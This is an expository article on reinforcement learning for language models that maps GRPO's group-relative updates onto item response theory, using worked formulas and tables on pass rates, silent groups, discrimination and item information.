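# Which prompts a model learns from in reinforcement learning: an account from item response theory

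## What do test items and training prompts have in common?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts questions or tasks, called prompts. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some prompts are more useful than others, and many training systems favour those the model solves only some of the time and drop those it always or never solves.

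Exam writers similarly try out questions, which they call items, on a sample of students and discard those that everybody passes or everybody fails. Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has had a theory of tests since the 1920s and a more exact one, item response theory, since the 1950s. Item response theory measures how hard an item is, how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones, and how much information a single answer provides. It is an open question whether these measures also explain what happens when trainers choose prompts that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and stating that question precisely requires terms from both fields.

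### One step of training

The most relevant training method here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the field's word for the model being trained.) Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current model writes several separate answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The rollouts for one prompt at one step form a group of size G. DeepSeek drew its prompts from about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 rollouts for each prompt. Groups of 8 or 16 are common, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which also explains the method's arithmetic plainly.

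Each rollout then receives a reward. In mathematics a checker compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests; the reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tasks without a single right answer, such as giving medical advice, need a judge, often another language model. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark every rollout yes or no against each criterion of a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. The usual way to combine such marks is to divide the points for the satisfied criteria by the points available, giving a reward between 0 and 1. The simpler 1-or-0 reward is the one that corresponds to a test item marked right or wrong.

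GRPO does not use the raw reward. It converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When rewards are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a group of G rollouts with k passes has a mean reward of k/G and a standard deviation of √(k(G − k))/G. If three of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √15/8, or about 0.484. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.29 for each pass and −0.77 for each fail.

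| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that pass | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 5 that fail | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

The three positive advantages add up to 3.87 and the five negative ones to −3.87, so all eight sum to zero. This holds for any group with mixed results, because the mean is subtracted from every reward before the division.

Under this rule, the advantage of a correct answer depends on how many of the other rollouts pass. If only one of the eight rollouts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure would have received −0.38. If seven had passed, each pass would have received +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a GRPO advantage as "the relative value of a completion to its peers", where "completion" means a rollout.

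An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward, and judges each answer against that prediction. The DeepSeek team replaced the prediction with the group's average reward, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

The step ends with an update to the model's parameters that makes the words in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in the others less probable. In the basic version, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout has the same advantage, so a failed solution with nine correct lines and one mistake counts against all ten lines. The DeepSeek team also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. To keep the change small, the software caps how much credit the update can gain from shifting a token's probability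 within one step, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The software then draws a new batch for the updated model to answer.

The pass rate p of a prompt is the probability that the current model's answer to it earns the reward. It can't be observed directly and must be estimated from rollouts. The eight rollouts in the group above give an estimate of 0.375, with a standard error of about 0.17 by the usual formula for a proportion. A contested prompt is one whose rollouts receive different rewards. A silent group is one in which all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, so every reward equals the mean and the comparison yields no update. Some training systems discard silent groups and draw replacements, a procedure known as dynamic sampling. Others use a band filter, which admits only prompts with a measured pass rate in a middle range.

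### How test builders judge an item

Classical test theory, which predates item response theory, describes an item with two statistics. Its difficulty is the share of test takers who pass it so, confusingly, a high difficulty value means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation between passing the item and the total score.

A small example shows why test builders want to know both an item's difficulty and its correlation with the total score. Five students finish a test with totals of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The three strongest pass the first item, and the students with totals of 10, 6 and 2 pass the second. Each item has a difficulty of 0.6, the share of students who passed it. The first item correlates with the total at 0.87, but the second has a correlation of zero, because the students who passed it and those who failed it both average 6 points. The second item may be ambiguous,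 or may depend on something the rest of the test does not measure, and its pass rate alone would not reveal the problem.

Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, give a working rule that an item in a test meant to rank people is poor if its difficulty value is too high or too low, or if its correlation with the total score is low. An item that everybody passes adds one point to every score, and an item that everybody fails adds none, so neither changes the ranking. The correlation is also undefined for such items, because its formula divides by the spread of the item's scores, which is zero. GRPO's formula has the same division by zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

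The cutoffs for items that are too easy or too hard are set by convention rather than derived mathematically. *Assessing the Validity and Reliability of a Questionnaire on Dietary Fibre-related Knowledge*, a study of Turkish students, rejected items that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of respondents answered correctly, and required an item-total correlation of at least 0.20. The survey in *Knowledgeability about organic food consumption and the factors behind it* used a range of 30% to 80% correct. The cutoffs can also depend on the purpose of the test. Hambleton and Jones point out that a test for awarding a scholarship to a few very able candidates should consist of items that most people would fail.

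Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 items written for the state tests in English and mathematics that American pupils take in grades 3 to 11. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons that included low discrimination, extreme difficulty, content errors, unfairness to some group of pupils, faulty scoring rules and corrupt data. Only 19% of the rejected items in the data held out to test their method had a usable explanation, so the share rejected for difficulty alone is unknown. These reasons suggest that we shouldn't take the analogy with training prompts too literally. Test builders have people read the items as well as count who passes them, whereas a filter on pass rates uses only the counts.

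### The item curve and its information

Classical difficulty depends on the test takers as well as the item, a weakness that matters for the comparison with training. An item's difficulty value rises when stronger students take it. Its discrimination also changes, and tends to be higher in a group of mixed ability than in a uniform one. Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch, Allan Birnbaum and others built item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s largely to separate the two, so that the item has its own numbers and the test taker has another.

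The theory places each test taker at a point on a scale of ability, written s here. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and in practice most values fall between −3 and +3. An item then has a curve that gives the probability of passing at each ability. In the two-parameter logistic model the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, now expressed as a position on the ability scale. A test taker with s = b has an even chance of passing. Higher b means a harder item, the reverse of the classical convention. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises near b. A common extension adds a guessing parameter, the chance that a test taker with very low ability passes.

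Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, works through an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1.0. A test taker at ability −1 passes it with probability 0.05. The probability rises to 0.18 at ability 0, 0.50 at ability 1, 0.82 at ability 2 and 0.95 at ability 3. Most of the change happens within one unit on either side of b, and beyond that the outcome becomes nearly certain.

Near-certainty is what makes an item uninformative, and the theory gives this an exact form. Item information is the amount by which one response to the item narrows the estimate of the test taker's ability. In the two-parameter model it equals

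I = a²p(1 − p)

As ability rises, the pass probability rises at the rate a·p(1 − p), which is the slope of the curve. A single pass-or-fail response has variance p(1 − p). Information is the square of the slope divided by this variance, so it measures how strongly the response depends on ability relative to how noisy it is. Dividing gives the formula a²p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals a²/4, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

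For Baker's item the peak is 0.56, at ability 1. Information drops to 0.34 one unit away on either side and to about 0.1 two units away. These numbers have a practical meaning, because the information of separate items adds up and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. Ten items like this one would place a test taker of ability 1 with a standard error of about 0.42. For a test taker of ability −1 the same ten items would leave a standard error of about 1.0, and it would take some 55 of them to reach the precision that the first test taker got from ten. (The figures for sets of items are calculations from Baker's formulas, not entries in Baker's tables.)

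The information formula squares discrimination, a, so a higher a adds a lot of information, but only for abilities close to the difficulty, b. Doubling a from 1.5 to 3 raises the peak from 0.56 to 2.25. Two units from b, though, the item with a = 3 gives only 0.02, about a fifth of what the item with a = 1.5 gives, because almost everyone that far from b is sure to pass or fail it.

A computerized adaptive test uses the formula to choose the next item. After each response, it estimates the test taker's ability and selects, from a bank of items with known parameters, the item with the most information at that estimate. Among items of equal discrimination, this is the item for which the test taker's chance of passing is closest to 50%.

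Baker stresses that difficulty and discrimination describe only the shape of an item's curve. They don't show whether the item is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Matching the two vocabularies

The table shows how one field might be described in the terms of the other. This is an analogy to examine, not an established result.

| In a test | In training |
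|---|---|
| Item | Prompt |
| Test taker | The model as it stands at one training step |
| One response, marked right or wrong | One rollout, with reward 1 or 0 |
| Item pass rate: the share of test takers who pass | Prompt pass rate: the chance that a rollout passes |

Researchers already routinely treat language models as test takers when evaluating them. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the right and wrong answers of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It starts from the same one- and two-parameter item response models used for pupils. Two language models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by seven correct answers overall, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on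 logical deductions about three objects. The two-parameter model cannot represent this reversal, because it gives the test taker with the higher ability a better chance on every item. Describing a language model's ability with a single number s is therefore a simplification, and a rough one when the prompts cover many kinds of task.

The pass rates in the last row of the table differ in that an item's classical pass rate comes from many people who each answer once, while a prompt's comes from one model that answers many times. A prompt's pass rate is therefore closer to the p of the item curve, the chance that a test taker of a given ability passes. Trainers can estimate p for a single model on a single prompt because eight rollouts are independent attempts. Examiners can rarely do this for a single pupil, who would remember a question after meeting it eight times. However, eight rollouts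 from one model give no information about discrimination, which is how steeply the curve rises. Estimating that requires the prompt's pass rate at several levels of ability, taken from different models or from the same model at different stages of training.

Yazdani and colleagues also used item response theory within GRPO, but their items are the criteria of a rubric and their test takers are individual rollouts. For each criterion, a small network predicts a difficulty and a discrimination from the text. The reward is the estimated level of quality that best explains a rollout's whole pattern of yes and no marks. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, training on this reward raised the average share of satisfied criteria across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points over GRPO with added-up points, though each condition had only one training run. The result shows that difficulty, discrimination and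 information can be useful during training. It does not test the pairing of items with prompts, because the method uses the theory to score rollouts and pick which criteria to judge, not to choose prompts.

Yazdani and colleagues also note that their setting differs from earlier uses of the theory, in which the examinee or model being measured is fixed. This difference matters most for the analogy. Hambleton and Jones grant that instruction may change a person's ability over time, but at the time of the test each person has one ability, which the test is meant to measure without changing it. Training, by contrast, is meant to change s, and it does so after every batch.

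If Baker's item keeps a = 1.5 and b = 1.0 while a model's ability rises from −1 to 1 and then to 3, the pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and then to 0.95, though the prompt itself has not changed. A test builder who drops an item as too hard for nine-year-olds can expect it to be too hard for next year's nine-year-olds as well, but a trainer who drops a prompt at the first stage has judged it against an ability that will soon change.

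Testing has a small-scale version of this problem. When teachers test a class before and after a course, Hambleton and Jones advise easier items for the first test and harder ones for the second, so that each test is most precise at the pupils' likely level of ability. In training, the model changes at every step. Yazdani and colleagues therefore refitted their difficulty and discrimination estimates on fresh rollouts during training. The refitted estimates correlated more closely with pass rates at the next step than estimates frozen at the start, by 1.7 percentage points. This small gain was measured on rubric criteria over one training run, and it doesn't show how quickly a whole prompt's pass rate goes out of date.

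## Why does a prompt with mixed results teach the most?

A prompt's pass rate drifts during training, but each update depends only on the rollouts the model has just written. When rewards are 1 or 0, the update from one group of rollouts has a short exact formula. The formula shows why a group with mixed rewards changes the model and a group with identical rewards does not. We can also use it to derive the quantity that GRPO in effect maximizes.

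### The update from one group

To make a rollout more probable, the training software computes its score vector, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the logarithm of the rollout's probability rises as that parameter increases. ("Score" is a statistical term here, unrelated to the checker's marks.) Moving the parameters along this vector makes the rollout more likely, and moving them in the opposite direction makes it less likely.

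GRPO multiplies each score vector by the rollout's advantage and averages the results:

update = (1/G) × sum of (advantage × score vector)

Suppose that k of the G rollouts pass. Each pass then has the advantage √((G − k)/k), and each failure has −√(k/(G − k)). Added up, the advantages of the k passes come to √(k(G − k)), and those of the failures come to the same amount with a minus sign. The sum therefore simplifies to

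update = √(k(G − k))/G × (mean score vector of the passes − mean score vector of the failures)

The multiplier in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. In the earlier example with three passes out of eight, the positive advantages added up to 3.87. Dividing that by 8 gives 0.484, the same standard deviation that GRPO divided the rewards by.

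Subtracting the mean alone would give a multiplier equal to the variance, k(G − k)/G². Dividing by the standard deviation then reduces the multiplier from the variance to the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits the division, so its multiplier is the variance.

| Passes out of 8 | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
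| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An even split has the largest multiplier in both columns. In GRPO, though, a group with a single pass already gets two thirds of the maximum, so having mixed results at all matters much more than having an even split.

The formula's other factor, the difference between the two mean score vectors, sets the direction of the update and also affects its size. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive the same formula for very large groups, where the multiplier becomes √(p(1 − p)). They warn that the multiplier does not determine the size of the update by itself, because the difference term varies with the prompt and the model. Two prompts that both split four to four can therefore move the model by very different amounts. They prove only an upper bound on the update's size, proportional to √(p(1 − p)). *Train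 Less, Learn More* (2026) has a similar theorem for the squared length of the update, with the variance as the multiplier.

### How often a group is silent

If the rollouts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is the sum, p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight it grows quickly as the pass rate approaches 1:

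| Pass rate p | Chance that a group of 8 is silent | Groups sampled per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 12.9 |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 125 |

The entries are calculated from the formula. The same figures apply to pass rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, because swapping passes and failures doesn't change the formula's result. At a pass rate of 0.999, a trainer would need about 1,000 rollouts to get one group that produces any update.

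Real datasets contain many prompts that a model almost never or almost always solves. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics dataset. Each problem has a published pass rate from 64 rollouts of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Treating those rates as exact, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups would be silent at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. They also count 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model never solved 4.0% of them in 64 attempts and always solved 7.2%.

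A record of 0 out of 64 does not prove that the pass rate is zero, because a prompt with a pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time. Some of the 11.2% would presumably produce a mixed group if the model had more attempts. The formula's figure of 17% for G = 64 is too high. The 64 recorded rollouts for each problem are themselves a group of 64, and only 11.2% of those groups were silent. The formula overshoots because a rate estimated from 64 attempts is often nearer to 0 or 1 than the true rate. The error is small for small groups. When Bay and Yearick drew groups of eight directly from the recorded rollouts, 43% were silent.

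These shares belong to one model and one dataset. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 problems from another mathematics collection, DAPO-17k. The model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never solved 34% of them, and its 7-billion-parameter sibling never solved 25.8%. (The preprint carries a notice that its results may change because of an issue under investigation.)

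Records from real training suggest that hard prompts differ from easy ones more in how often they give a mixed group than in how strong the resulting update is. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in runs with groups of eight, prompts that improved slowly gave a mixed group on an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts. When a mixed group did form, the average of one over the standard deviation was 2.84 for the slow prompts and 2.43 for the easy ones. By the identity, the slow prompts' multiplier was only about 14% smaller. The frequency of mixed groups doesn't fully explain the slow improvement, because 35 of the 156 slow prompts gave mixed groups at least as often as the average prompt that the model did learn.

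### How many rollouts a prompt needs

Silent groups also lower the average update, since each one counts as zero. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from groups of size G with the average from very large groups. For groups of eight, the average update is 93% of the large-group value at p = 0.5 and 54% at p = 0.05.

To reach 95%, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 rollouts and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. For 99% the numbers are 51 and 273. An approximate rule for falling short by no more than a fraction ε is

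G ≈ 1/(8ε p(1 − p))

The rule works best when groups are large. For the 95% target it gives 10 and 53, but the exact value for the second is 69. The rule underestimates it because it doesn't fully account for silent groups.

Bay and Yearick conclude that a single group size for all prompts uses too many rollouts on medium prompts and too few on very easy or very hard ones. That follows if the aim is to match the large-group update on every prompt, but it is less clear if the aim is to learn the most from a fixed number of rollouts. At p = 0.05, using 69 rollouts instead of 8, about 8.6 times as many, multiplies the average update by about 1.8, though it also makes the update less noisy. A trainer might do better to use the extra rollouts on other prompts.

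### What dividing by the standard deviation optimizes

A seemingly technical change to the update rule can change what training optimizes. Plain policy gradient, the simplest rule, multiplies each rollout's score vector by its raw reward. On average, this gives the gradient of the pass rate p, the direction in which p rises fastest. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the average direction unchanged because the score vectors of a model's own rollouts average to zero. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean and adjusts the reward no further, so it also follows this gradient.

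GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, and this divides the gradient of p in the average update by the same amount. By the chain rule, the result is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), a curve that rises from 0 to π as p goes from 0 to 1 and is steepest at both ends. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) both derive this function. Statisticians use it to make the sampling noise in a proportion roughly equal at every value of p.

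Davis and Recht show that for a finite group, GRPO's objective is a slightly different increasing function of p, which approaches the arcsine curve as the group grows. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The larger this constant is, the closer the objective is to p itself.

A third approach is rejection sampling, in which the trainer throws away the failures and trains the model to imitate the passes. The mean score vector of the passes is, on average, the gradient of log p. With a fixed number of rollouts, the objective is only approximately log p, because some groups contain no passes to imitate. Davis and Recht note that the objective is exactly log p if the trainer keeps sampling until there are a set number of passes.

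All of these functions are highest at p = 1, so a model able to solve every prompt would reach the same end point under any of them. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any of the others to p itself, but they say the choice may affect the course of training. This caveat applies to most practical cases, because no real run ends with every prompt solved, and prompts compete for changes to the same parameters.

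Experiments so far disagree on how much the choice matters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested variants of GRPO on a one-billion-parameter model with school mathematics problems. Two runs of Dr. GRPO, which also drops a division by answer length, reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for a standard run. That difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, though training lasted only 80 steps. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in 1,000-step runs with two Qwen3 models. Its method, MaxRL, is a less noisy relative of rejection sampling and approaches log p as the group grows. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, and it was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient when a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer from many attempts.

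### Credit for improvement and the size of the update

GRPO is often described as favouring very easy and very hard prompts, and also as learning most from prompts of medium difficulty. Both claims are correct. They seem to contradict each other, but they refer to different quantities.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its pass rate on a prompt is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), an S-shaped curve like that of a test item. A small change in θ then changes the pass rate by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

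The weight is the credit that an objective gives for each unit of improvement in p. For GRPO it is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. The update is this weight multiplied by the rate at which p responds:

1/√(p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = √(p(1 − p))

The result is largest in the middle. Near the ends GRPO gives more credit for each unit of improvement, but the pass rate responds so sluggishly that the update is smaller anyway. With groups of eight, silence shrinks it further:

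| Pass rate p | Weight per unit of p | Update, very large group | Average update, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 0.03 | 0.0026 |

These values are calculated from the published formulas. From the first row to the last, the weight grows about sixteenfold, while the average update from groups of eight falls by a factor of about 176. This comparison does not establish whether the update also matches item information, which peaks at the same place.

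The claim that GRPO favours the extremes makes sense as a comparison with Dr. GRPO, whose update in this model is p(1 − p) and shrinks even faster as the pass rate p approaches 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, Big-Math prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

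In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Some of this advantage may come from larger steps, since GRPO's multiplier exceeds Dr. GRPO's at every pass rate. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or harm another, unlike in a language model.

Some objectives give their largest update away from the middle pass rates. Rejection sampling has the weight 1/p, so its update in the one-parameter model is 1 − p, which is largest for prompts that the model almost never solves. A finite group of rollouts gives a smaller update on average, because hard prompts often produce no passes. With eight rollouts, the average update is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^8), which peaks at a pass rate of about 0.24. A trainer who wants to raise log p should therefore choose somewhat harder prompts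 than a trainer using GRPO.

### Does the middle also teach the most in a real model?

A large update is useful only if it points in a good direction, and one based on few rollouts may mostly reflect noise. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that the variance of the difference between the mean over passes and the mean over failures is proportional to 1/(G p(1 − p)). This variance is large when p is near 0 or 1 because one of the two means then rests on very few rollouts. For the update without the division, Zhang and colleagues derive a matching limit: when p is below 1/4 or above 3/4, the signal-to-noise ratio is below 4Gp(1 − p).

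Decugis and colleagues argue that the best multiplier would be p(1 − p), as in Dr. GRPO, if prompts of every difficulty carried an equally strong signal, but that it peaks at a value of p below 0.5 if harder prompts carry a stronger one. They tested this by training two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems. The 32-billion-parameter model did best with the peak at 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with the peak at one third, which suggests that it had more to learn from hard problems. Both results put the most useful prompts in a broad middle region, but neither the arithmetic of the group nor the noise alone determines exactly where they lie.

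*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the point more directly by removing silent prompts and training separately on the easy, medium and hard prompts that remained. Medium prompts gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones gave the smallest. A mixture of easy and medium prompts did better than the full dataset.

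However, which prompts teach the most depends on what the trainer measures. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy and hard subsets of a mathematics dataset. Rewards during training rose mainly on the easy problems. But on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 1.1 percentage points after training on hard problems and fell by 2.4 points after training on easy ones. They ran each configuration only once, so differences this small are weak evidence.

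### Where the formula stops applying

The identity assumes rewards of 1 or 0. With graded rewards, rollouts no longer fall into two classes, and the update becomes the covariance between reward and score vector, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division can be harmful. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using scoring rules that give honest probabilities the highest average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probabilities too extreme and worsened its scores, while the accuracy of its top answer stayed about the same.

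Another assumption is that the rollouts come from the model in its current state, which holds for the first update after sampling. Trainers often make several updates from one batch, and the model has changed by the later ones. GRPO then clips the credit for large changes in a token's probability. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that the factor √(p(1 − p)) remains after clipping, with p taken from the model that generated the rollouts. Clipping changes the other factor, because some tokens stop contributing to the difference between passes and failures.

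The formula also leaves out the KL term, a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, with the drift measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty can pull the model back towards the reference even when a group is silent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealized version of GRPO that fully solves the optimization problem in each round of training instead of taking one small step. In this version, the odds of passing after each round equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the previous pass rate and the strength of the penalty. A prompt's progress therefore depends on the reference model's pass rate as well as on the mixture of results in the latest group.

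## Is a prompt's learning signal the same as an item's information?

GRPO's update is the product of two factors, and the pass rate determines only one of them, the standard deviation of the rewards. The other is the difference between the mean score vectors of passes and failures, which may correspond to the discrimination a in item response theory. If it does, item information would predict which prompts change the model most. The two match exactly under the strong assumption that training changes only one thing about the model, a single ability s.

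### The update when only ability changes

Suppose that every prompt has an item curve with its own a and b, and that training can only raise or lower s. Each score vector then shrinks to one number, the rate at which the logarithm of a rollout's probability rises with s. On average, this number is the slope of log p for the passes and the slope of log(1 − p) for the failures. For the two-parameter curve this gives

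mean over passes = a(1 − p)

mean over failures = −ap

difference = a

The difference between passes and failures is therefore the discrimination. In a large group GRPO multiplies it by √(p(1 − p)), and since item information is I = a²p(1 − p),

GRPO update along s = a√(p(1 − p)) = √I

The Dr. GRPO update is the plain slope of the item curve, a·p(1 − p).

The link as a whole is an idealized calculation from published formulas, not a published theorem, but parts of it have been published. Bay and Yearick give the case a = 1, where the S-shaped curve has the single parameter θ. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves that, for a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, the size of the plain policy gradient is p(1 − p) times a positive factor that depends on the prompt and the model's parameters. This factor appears in the same position as a.

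The closest published result comes from Yazdani and colleagues, who treat each rollout as a test taker with an unknown quality. They prove that for any score calculated from a rollout's rubric marks, the squared slope of the average score with respect to quality, divided by the score's variance, cannot exceed the information in the marks. A single pass-or-fail reward reaches this limit. GRPO divides the slope of the average reward by the reward's standard deviation, which gives the square root of the limit. Their proof uses a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic one, but the link between GRPO's signal and information holds for any smooth curve, because information is always the squared slope over p(1 − p).

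The GRPO update scales with the square root of an item's information, so ranking prompts by either one gives the same order. Doubling a quadruples an item's information, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out, but it only doubles the GRPO update. Ranking prompts by their Dr. GRPO updates can give a different order. A prompt with a = 2 and a pass rate of 0.9 has more information than one with a = 1 and a pass rate of 0.5 (0.36 against 0.25), but its Dr. GRPO update is smaller (0.18 against 0.25).

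### Three prompts

| Prompt | a | p | Information | GRPO update | Dr. GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, solved half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flat, solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Steep, usually solved | 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Pass rates alone don't distinguish the first two prompts, but the steep one gives an update four times as large. Raising the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9 requires the model's ability to rise by 1.1 units on the steep prompt and 4.4 units on the flat one, which is nearly three quarters of the usual range of ability.

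Under GRPO, the steep prompt that the model usually solves also produces an update 2.4 times as large as the flat prompt that it solves half the time. The steep prompt would keep some advantage until its pass rate reached about 0.984. Silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, narrow the lead, but with eight rollouts the average update is still about 0.42 for the steep prompt and 0.23 for the flat one. Yet a filter that keeps only prompts with pass rates from 0.25 to 0.75 would drop the steep prompt while keeping the flat one.

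Theories of prompt selection often leave out the discrimination parameter, a. For example, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards. Because this is only a lower bound, prompts with the same variance, such as the first two in the table, can still differ greatly in expected improvement.

How much the omission matters depends on how widely real prompts differ in discrimination, a. Test questions can differ widely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated a for the items in several safety benchmarks. The standard deviation of a divided by its mean ranged from 0.46 for SimpleSafety to 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, which has a few highly discriminating items and many weak ones. The spread among training prompts may be smaller or larger.

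It is also hard to estimate a well enough to use it. When Yazdani and colleagues predicted one rubric mark from the others, letting a vary between criteria improved their accuracy measure only from 79.4% to 79.5%. *Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to choose examples for comparing differently worded instructions to a language model. A version that gave every item the same a did 2.3 percentage points better over five tasks than one that estimated a for each item. There were results from only about 50 instructions, and an extra parameter for each item easily fits noise in a sample that small.

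### Eight rollouts are not eight test takers

Because all the rollouts in a group come from one model at the same s, a split of four passes and four failures looks the same whether the prompt is steep or flat. The score vectors contain more information than the pass counts. In the one-ability model, the difference between the scores of a pass and a failure equals a, so a trainer could in principle estimate a from the gradients of a single group. But in a real network this difference is a vector with billions of entries, and it can be long without pointing towards any general ability. A step along it may mostly make one memorized answer more likely. A prompt that is flat with respect to mathematical ability can therefore still change the model a lot.

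Estimating discrimination from results alone requires a population that varies in ability. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) used 1.7 million student responses to school problems and required at least 50 responses for each item. A trainer could try to create such a population by telling one model to answer as a weak, average or strong student. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested this approach with 42 language models and 793 reading questions whose discrimination among real students was known. They gave each model three such roles and a neutral instruction, then calculated each question's discrimination from the pooled answers. Among questions at the same level of English, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.231 with the human values, and most of that came from differences between models, not from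 the roles. The study tried to predict discrimination among people, so it doesn't show how well role-play would predict discrimination among models.

### Checkpoints as test takers

The versions of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, can serve as a population of test takers because they differ in ability and can all attempt the same prompts. Ma and colleagues prove that when all discriminations equal 1, an item's power to tell apart two test takers of slightly different ability is approximately the item's information times the squared difference in their abilities. This suggests that for two neighbouring checkpoints, the most informative prompt is the one whose results best show that the model has improved.

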